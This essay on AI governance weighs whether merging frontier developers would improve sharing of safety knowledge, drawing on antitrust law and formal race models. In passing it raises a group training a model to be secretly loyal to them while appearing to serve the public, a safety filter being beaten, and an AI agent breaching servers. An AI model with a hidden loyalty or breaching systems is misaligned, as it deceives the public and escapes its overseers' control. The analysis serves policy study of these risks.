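MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options, but describes the specifics in the Forethought note as almost certainly off and doesn't currently plan to take the research further. The main doubts are that such a regime would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. MacAskill also expects that involving more countries could make information harder to secure than in a purely American project, which would give the managers a reason to share less with their partners.

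### The argument in five premises

None of these proposals sets out the sharing argument step by step. Assembled from their parts, it has five premises:

1. Developers withhold safety knowledge because it gives them an edge over competitors.
2. A single project removes that edge among its members.
3. Shared staff and equipment make tacit knowledge cheap to pass on.
4. A monopoly gives the project time to act on what it learns.
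5. The project's new secrecy does not cancel these gains.

If all five hold, members of a single project would share more safety knowledge than competing developers do, share it sooner, and be better able to use it.

Brundage is the only one of these authors who directly says that companies keep secrets to gain an edge. Brundage notes that one company's publications on new capabilities fairly often surprise people at the others, so each must know things that the rest don't. This is reasonable evidence that companies have separate secrets about capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about warnings and test methods, which may stay private because of embarrassment, legal risk or simple neglect. Hausenloy and colleagues object to development behind closed doors, but they blame competition for unsafe products rather than for withheld warnings. MacAskill doesn't discuss why companies withhold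 safety knowledge. Formal models of AI races cover the effect of competition in more detail than any of these plans.

MacAskill's profit-sharing rule gives the best reason to think that a merger would remove the competitive advantage of withholding safety knowledge. A company that gives a rival its best safety filter today may lose customers. Members paid from a common pool would lose nothing when another team used their filter, and would gain if it prevented an accident. The TIME article simply states that MAGIC would be free of competitive pressure. But the founders would need MacAskill's safeguards, such as divided weights and shutdown switches, only if members still had reasons to fear each other. A merger could end the commercial rivalry and leave much of the military rivalry in place. For example, a member's intelligence service might find a flaw in the project's model and keep it secret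 in case it became useful later.

The claim about tacit knowledge is mostly assumed rather than argued for. Brundage comes closest to arguing for it, noting that experts are scattered across companies and proposing on-site research. Hausenloy and colleagues want the world's leading experts in one facility, but concede that the experts wouldn't need to move there because so much of the work can be done remotely. That may be true of writing code, but is less obviously true of passing on tacit knowledge.

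By contrast, every proposal that explains its reasoning in any detail argues that a monopoly would give its developer more time. MacAskill, who considers this the main benefit, argues that once AI is speeding up its own development, a developer that could stop for even a few months would be much better placed to keep it safe. Brundage adds that if one project had a very large lead, smaller ones would no longer be tempted to neglect safety, since they couldn't catch up even by ignoring it altogether. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety.

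A warning that takes three months to arrive is of little use if everyone has released a new model by then. With a pause, it could still arrive before the next training run. The extra time would make disclosure more valuable, but it wouldn't give anyone a new reason to disclose.

The claim that new secrecy won't cancel the gains has the weakest support. Brundage argues for it, and would loosen internal divisions that went too far. MAGIC's design counts against it, because its researchers would need clearance to share findings with colleagues in member countries. MacAskill calls for very strong information security but doesn't explain how researchers would exchange findings under it. Critics of centralisation also fear abuse of power and the loss of outside scrutiny.

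### Reporting inside a secretive project

Someone defending a single project would have to show that people could still share bad news within it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how they might, using semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The study concerns a project run by the US government alone and takes no position on whether to create one. It does identify one advantage over competing companies: a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that a less careful rival would ignore it. At the time, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

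Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever they increased computing power by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. OpenAI, by comparison, took about a month to pass on its own record of the Medicare breach.

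The engineer who beat the filter might not set off any of these triggers, because they cover new capabilities and this would be a failed safeguard on a model whose capabilities were already known. Unless the rules named such failures, the discovery might not come out until the next quarterly report. The reports would also go to the leadership rather than to other engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes regular meetings among the safety teams, and perhaps weekly ones between them and the staff who monitor compliance and risk. A warning about a filter seems more likely to spread through those meetings.

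Staff may also see a danger and be afraid to mention it. The study recommends a dissent channel that obliges managers to resolve complaints, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews each case. A representative could speak for the person complaining, who would stay anonymous, since fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using such channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation. It is unclear whether existing whistleblower law would protect staff who complain, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to settle that. Any member of the technical staff could order a short halt to a training run, but extending it would require more senior approval.

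Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts, independent of the project's management, the power to stop the project from training or using a model. The board would see whatever the project's contractors could see. A special inspector general could also audit the work. If the project came under the Department of Defense, existing law would require a report on the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and to the public within another 60 days, leaving out anything that might threaten national security. An outsider could therefore wait about eight months to read about an incident, and the redactions might remove the details needed to fix the same fault elsewhere.

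Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project share more with foreign governments in two situations. A separate team with looser security clearances could work with other countries on ways to verify limits on AI development. And if the project stopped training because of a credible risk of catastrophe, the United States should tell China about the pause, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and start negotiating a treaty. The plan has no similar rule for telling China, or even an American ally, about an ordinary failure such as the broken filter.

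## The case for linking separate developers

Someone can think that AI companies share too little and still not want to merge them. The alternative is to keep several developers and help them share more, through faster incident reports, clearer law, common standards, outside inspectors or a joint laboratory for safety research. On this view, OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare portal is a reason to set a reporting deadline, and a merger would be a slow and risky way to get one.

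### What competition rewards

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, goes through the case point by point. They define centralising as merging all Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one, and they treat "Western" as mostly American. They are therefore arguing against a single national project or an American-led coalition, and parts of their argument don't apply to a project that includes China.

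Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because competition also rewards safety. A developer can gain by finding faults in its rivals' systems, by publishing safety research to look more responsible than they do, and by making safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Anthropic has long used a version of this "race to the top" argument to defend its own position at the frontier. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* summarises the argument that a leading company can publish its safety practices, hire the best researchers and influence policy, and that rivals will copy the practices they see working.

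When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each published faults in the other's products. Colleagues in a merged organisation might have found the same faults, but they would have had less reason to tell the public. However, a company gets credit for a good paper or for catching a competitor's mistake, and very little for admitting its own. It also has a reason to keep a safeguard to itself, because having one that its rivals lack makes it look safer than they do. The race to the top probably encourages companies to share test methods and research more than incident reports and safeguards.

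Supporters of a merger would replace the scrutiny of rivals with deliberate checks. Brundage would let outside scientists study the project's models, and Hastings-Woodhouse would give an independent board the power to stop training. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such checks would depend on the project's policy rather than on its need to survive in a market, so its leaders could abandon them more easily. The leaders could deny outside scientists access to the models, but they could not stop a competitor from looking for faults.

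### Whether one Western project would slow the race

Regulation could make competition less dangerous without ending it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models, so that nobody could get ahead by skipping safety work. One objection is that governments won't pass such rules in time, and events in 2026 partly support it. Bloomberg judged in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation soon (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Work on such laws has continued, however. A revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

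Hadshar and Davidson concede that regulation may be very unlikely to prevent harmful racing without a merger, but they add that a good single project would depend on the same government's competence. If Congress can't agree on a reporting deadline, it would probably struggle to design a merger too.

Teams inside a merged project might still race each other. Advocates of a single project can fairly reply that a manager who knows about a safeguard can order two teams to share it, while nobody can give that order to two companies.

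The larger dispute is about China. Hadshar and Davidson agree with MacAskill that pooling computing power might give the United States enough of a lead to slow down later, but they list several ways this could fail. China might also centralise, and do it faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the Western project. China might try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

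Their best guess is that racing between the two countries would get worse, though they acknowledge they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond. The objection is also much weaker against Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint American and Chinese laboratory, because both main rivals would be members. But if a Western merger intensified the race, each side would have more reason to treat its safety findings as military secrets, and Chinese developers might lose access to research that American companies now publish.

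A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more attractive target and might face serious attacks earlier. Advocates of a merger can reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Hadshar and Davidson think that the US government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Better security would also help the companies share knowledge, since a developer can safely send more detail to a rival that is unlikely to leak it.

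### Power, and who would notice its abuse

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AGI development is probably harmful overall, because it would concentrate too much power. A single project would have no Western competitor, less incentive to sell its best systems to everyone else, and closer ties to the US government. They worry that a small group could use the project to seize permanent control, for example by training a model to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve the public.

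A hidden loyalty is another fault that outsiders need to know about. With several developers, experts outside the company responsible would have the skill to find it and a motive to expose it. In a monopoly, most of the people able to find it would work for the project, and some of those deciding whether to disclose it might be responsible for it. Better reporting procedures would do little if the people running them were involved.

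Hadshar and Davidson wrote that they had not seen any plan whose checks were nearly strong enough, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those checks. MacAskill's later draft treaty, which includes divided model weights and shutdown switches, is one attempt at an answer. Another reply is that fewer, more powerful projects might be safer despite this danger, because each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control.

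Which danger is greater depends on how likely a loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. A reader who thought the risk was 50% could accept most of their arguments and still favour a merger. They stress that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good.

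They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Some of their ideas for better versions would spread a good deal of knowledge between developers. One would require the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. They propose this to limit the leader's advantage, but it would also let rivals study the internals of fairly advanced models. Another is a central project that does only safety testing and pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), then gives several companies access to models near the frontier to adapt and sell. Since these companies would build on the same models, a flaw that one found would often affect the rest.

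### What antitrust law lets competitors share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so a company can't defend one by showing that it had a good purpose.

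Felstead finds that some forms of safety collaboration carry much more legal risk than others. The table combines this analysis with later legal commentary.

| What competitors do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or warn of a vulnerability | Low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold it |
| Give each other access to unreleased models | Depends on what the access reveals | A rival might infer release dates or product plans |
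| Set common safety thresholds for releasing models | Uncertain | Members could influence when a competitor's product reaches the market |
| Pause when a shared auditor finds a danger in any member's model | Substantial | One company's failed test would stop another company's work |
| Agree directly to pause development | Highest | A court might see it as a restriction on output and refuse to consider the safety case |

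The engineer with the broken filter wants to send a technical warning, which is among the safest exchanges. The law is a much bigger obstacle when companies want to act together on a warning by delaying their models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why good intentions might not protect them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies could argue that their risks are far larger, but no court has yet decided whether that matters. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

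Fear of a lawsuit can discourage lawful exchanges too. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases even if federal officials approve of the collaboration. In April 2026 a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about American companies' cooperation against Chinese copying of their models. Assefi said the division monitored such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit that accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably cite either Assefi's answer or the lawsuit when advising against meeting competitors.

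Felstead proposes four main ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- **Extend the law on joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and lets the partners limit possible damages to actual losses. Much joint safety work probably qualifies. Congress could add a narrow exception for temporary pauses with defined safety triggers.
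- **Exempt the exchange of safety information.** The model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information shared to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models.
- **Issue new guidelines.** In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants a replacement with a safe harbour for AI safety work. The old safe harbours probably wouldn't have helped, because they covered groups with at most 20% of a market, or joint research with at least three independent rivals.
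- **Ask the Justice Department first.** Companies can describe a planned collaboration and request a business review letter. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The last answer could leave a company more worried than before.

Guidelines and letters are quicker to produce than legislation but offer weaker protection, because they don't bind private plaintiffs or later administrations. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February and closed the comment period in May, but had not yet issued a replacement.

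A merger wouldn't avoid antitrust law either. The Clayton Act forbids anticompetitive mergers, and a merger of the leading AI developers would be an obvious one for regulators to challenge. A single project would almost certainly need its own legislation, which would be a much bigger request than a law that only protected the exchange of warnings.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development until safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express). Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for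 permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the essay's call within hours.

The companies didn't agree that they needed a waiver. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said that none of the companies had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 7 October Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had since approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated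 slowdown.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspected that the companies wanted both regulation and an exemption to keep out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward was more receptive, saying the government might update a 2014 statement on cybersecurity to cover new threats from AI. That statement reassured companies that they could exchange technical information about attacks, as long as they didn't discuss prices, customers or business plans.

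The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published similar views from a panel of outside experts on 17 November. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One member warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

A narrower proposal is better suited to sharing safety knowledge. A bill from Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. According to Claims Journal, the sponsors' text has gone into an annual defence bill. The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate failed to begin debate in July, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In late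 November, lawmakers still hoped to finish by the end of the year. The cybersecurity law that Felstead takes as a model is itself authorised only until 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

The failure to get a waiver is weak evidence about whether rivals can warn each other, because the companies asked mainly for freedom to slow down together, which the law restricts most. A single project does have an advantage here, since its managers could stop all its teams at once without an agreement between competitors. Congress could achieve part of this by requiring developers to pause when a model crosses a set threshold. Felstead notes that obeying such a law would not count as a conspiracy.

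Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The same objection could apply to a channel for sharing warnings if only the largest companies could join. A developer in Toronto would then be left out, as it would be from an American merger, and the channel would not make its users safer.

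### Standards and inspection

In July 2026 Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning their own Standards Authority. Such a body wouldn't need to give any company access to another's models. If it defined what counts as a serious incident and how to describe one, developers could recognise a failure in someone else's report, and outside auditors could apply the same tests everywhere. American law also protects standards organisations by applying the rule of reason while they develop standards, which puts them in a better legal position than companies making private agreements.

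Standards can also favour the companies that write them. *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a developer who influences a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model passes. Including independent members in the standards body and publishing the reasons for its decisions would reduce that danger. Agreeing on a common form doesn't oblige anyone to send it, so a standards body would still do little about the broken filter unless its rules required developers to warn each other quickly.

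Some campaigners for binding limits on AI want countries to start by agreeing on red lines and creating an agency to check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. They think the main problem is enforcement, since governments and companies already know of capabilities they consider too dangerous, but nobody can make a developer stop. In their view, a new research laboratory wouldn't change a reckless company's incentives, and merging the existing companies would be far harder than setting up an inspectorate. They also argue that international rules often come before detailed institutions. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before the Montreal Protocol's controls on specific chemicals.

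Inspectors could get knowledge that companies would never volunteer. They would also see several developers, so they might notice similar incidents at different companies. But their job would be to check whether a company had broken a rule, not to learn how to repair a safeguard, and confidentiality terms might stop them from sharing what they saw. In the Medicare case, unless inspectors had searched the agents' activity themselves, they would have found nothing in OpenAI's records until its staff noticed the breach.

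The argument for inspection first is strongest if developers mainly lack the will to be careful. If they don't yet know how to control their systems, inspectors can order them to stop but can't tell them how to continue safely. An essay in Lawfare also cautions anyone copying international inspection agencies, such as the IAEA, to consider their limitations. These agencies depend on states to let them in, and an AI inspectorate would need both the United States and China to agree.

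The first step in Amodei's plan is a private version of inspection, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies much as supervisors work inside large banks. These voluntary inspectors would have less power than public ones but could start sooner. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, observes that this step requires no coordination between competitors. It therefore avoids most of the antitrust problem, and Anthropic could commit to it without waiting for anyone else.

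### Pooling safety research alone

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al.) proposes a joint safety laboratory, a middle option between a full merger of developers and better channels between them. The economic argument is that safety research benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so each company and country has a reason to do too little. A joint laboratory could spread the cost and take on projects too large for a university. With no product to protect, it could also publish more freely than a company or a secretive AGI project. Chatham House notes that no single, coordinated global institution yet does this work.

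Ho and colleagues identify two main difficulties. The laboratory could struggle to get access to the newest models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that train them. Those companies would then have fewer people able to recognise a problem, argue for a delay or apply the laboratory's results.

The arrangements for outside evaluators in 2026 suggest a partial answer to both. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can give independent researchers access to its systems without giving them a copy of the model. A joint laboratory could place staff inside developers on similar terms, which would also keep them close to the engineers whose tacit knowledge they need. But admitting a large international staff, including citizens of rival countries, would be a much bigger step for a company than admitting a few evaluators. The companies would have to trust the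 laboratory's security, and probably its member governments too.

Canada and Germany took a step in this direction in September 2026 by funding LawZero. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, launched this non-profit in Montreal in 2025. Its main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would try to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

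LawZero reduces the access problem by building its own system instead of mainly studying other people's. If the system works, a developer could adopt it without revealing much to a competitor, and a country outside the funding group might be able to use it too. But to show that the system can supervise the most capable agents, LawZero will eventually need to test it on them, which depends on the companies that own them. It also competes with those companies for researchers. Two governments are a small coalition, and neither has a leading frontier developer it could easily order to cooperate.

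## How far competition explains withholding

People who want to merge AI developers and people who want to link them disagree about why developers withhold safety knowledge. If a company withholds a finding mainly because a rival would profit from it, a merger would address the cause. But if the main reason is embarrassment, legal risk or neglect, the company would probably behave much the same after a merger. Part of this question can be studied with formal models of technology races, which describe what a competitor gains or loses by being careful, fast or open.

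### When a developer gains by sharing

A small inequality makes the choice easier to see. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published model. A developer gains by sharing a piece of safety knowledge with a rival when

rL > aV

Here r is the fall in the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe, and L is what the developer itself would lose in one. On the other side, a is the fall in the developer's chance of winning the commercial prize, such as market leadership, and V is the value of that prize.

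Suppose L is 100 and V is 50. Sharing a good safeguard might lower the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe by 0.02, but also let the rival release a stronger product and lower the developer's chance of winning by 0.10. The developer would gain 2 and lose 5 by sharing, so it keeps the safeguard to itself. Sharing a set of test questions might reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount but lower the developer's chance of winning by only 0.01. The developer would then gain 2 and lose 0.5, so it would share the questions despite the competition.

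Pooling therefore matters most for dual-use safety knowledge, and it only works if the members expect the merger to last. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the project will break up and its members will compete again, the expected loss from sharing the safeguard is 2.5, which is still more than the gain of 2. In this example, the developer will share only if it thinks the chance of a break-up is below 40%.

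The inequality includes only the developer's own losses. If each of three developers would lose 100 in a catastrophe, sharing the safeguard would be worth 6 to the group, and any chance of the prize that its owner lost would go to another developer. As a group, the three would want the safeguard shared, even though its owner would not.

Some drawbacks of sharing, such as embarrassment, legal risk and staff time, have little to do with rivals. If those drawbacks added up to more than 1.5, the developer wouldn't share the test questions either, and a merger wouldn't necessarily change that. OpenAI's slow warning about the Medicare portal may be an example.

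### What rivals know about each other

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

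The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. How safe the winner is depends on what the teams know:

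- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team.

Safety is capped at 1 in all of these cases. With full information, a winner with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would have a safety level of only 0.3. The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

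| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk. A team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

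More information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind also cuts them. But when enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce both their number and the enmity between them. In the example with two fully informed teams, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. This supports a merger as a way to make developers more careful, but it doesn't show that they would share safety knowledge. In the model, every team already knows how to be completely safe and only has to accept the delay, so no team has safety knowledge that the others lack.

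In the model, the dangerous information is about capability, and some safety reports contain it. Competitors who read that an AI agent broke into another company's servers also learn how good the agent is at hacking. A developer could worry that sharing such a report would make its competitors hurry. Colleagues in a merged organisation could read it without hurrying, provided they had really stopped competing.

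A team might also care less about winning if the winner had to give up part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by AI firms to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winners and losers, so it works like a fall in enmity, and firms take more care. Firms would often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous. In the inequality, the pledge would lower V, so developers might share more even if they never merged. However, a company that made such large profits might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

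Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the warning about information by adding luck to the race. The highest score always wins in the earlier model, but here it only improves the odds, more so when the race is more decisive. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20.

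Two rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. In the main example, which assumes high enmity, revealing both sides' capabilities is safer than letting each side know only its own when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners does little to help a rival win and even close rivals stay fairly careful.

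Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can backfire. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented that rush.

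They expect races to be more decisive near the end of research than in its early stages. If AI follows that pattern, developers will probably become more reluctant to reveal their capabilities as AGI gets closer, which is also when they would most need to warn each other about new kinds of failure.

In their model, a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running risky tests, because each side then benefits less from its own care. A developer that is well behind may therefore be worth warning even if it has no chance of reaching AGI first.

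### Sharing to keep a rival out

Competition can also motivate sharing. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader gives knowledge to a country that is behind so that country stays out of the race.

In the model, two countries build up AI knowledge over many periods. In each period, a country decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both countries. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI", which gives a lasting benefit to the country that reaches it first and does lasting harm to the other. At the end of each period, the leader can share any part of its extra knowledge with the other country.

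Under the deal in the paper, the laggard does no research. Every time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets tested technology without paying to develop it. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard doesn't repeat its mistakes. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

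Sometimes the deal works only when the gap is moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two, both sides accept the deal. At a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it is no longer worried enough about the laggard. When Stafford and Trager assume that losing the race is less bad, the deal fails at every gap, since the leader won't share discoveries to avoid a race it hardly fears.

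Money can't always replace knowledge in such a deal. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. The laggard might foresee this and refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. The deal can sometimes work even if one side can't check whether the other is cheating.

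If this is right, the premise that rivalry stops sharing is only partly true, because a leader may share when it has a rival worth bargaining with. A single project with an unbeatable lead would not have this reason to help outsiders, although it might still want to prevent accidents that would harm its own members. The model is less informative about ordinary warnings. In it, the leader trades knowledge that can include ways to operate a technology safely, but it always gives away its older discoveries first, whereas a warning about a filter that broke last week would be useful because it was new.

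Helping a rival can also make that rival more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power and finds that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because nobody else can keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. Where safety measures greatly reduce performance, however, a subsidy that brings developers closer together tends to make all of them less careful. Giving a dual-use safeguard to a laggard might have a similar effect if it helped the laggard catch up. In the inequality, r would then be small or even negative, and a developer could have a genuine safety reason for keeping the safeguard to itself.

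### Three labs and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition for the prize contributes to a dangerous race. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of three labs always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also keeps risky models in use for longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

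When the three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and maximised their combined value, they would put 0.06% into this research and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much safety a lab has to gain before it will accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a 0.25% cut in cumulative hazard (the total danger over the whole period) would be enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for future income. Another 0.5 points come from the "hazard externality", which arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, while the other two labs bear the rest. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest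 for the prize.

The share of the extra catastrophe risk that the contest explains depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the racing labs' chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

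Gan repeats the exercise for a less dangerous technology, with a 25% chance of catastrophe when the labs race.

| Share of the extra risk due to the contest | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, then, competition for the prize explains about half of the extra risk, and more when the technology is more dangerous. Merging all the labs would remove both causes of the extra risk, since a single owner would take all the danger into account and have no competitors. By Gan's formula, a lone lab would require no more safety in return for a month's delay than the common rule does. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, so this applies much better to a project open to all major powers than to a national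 one.

Partial mergers would help too. With two labs instead of three, each uses 11% of its computing power for capability research, the period lasts about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, capability research takes up all the computing power not used for safety, and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab doesn't in itself add danger. If it does, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

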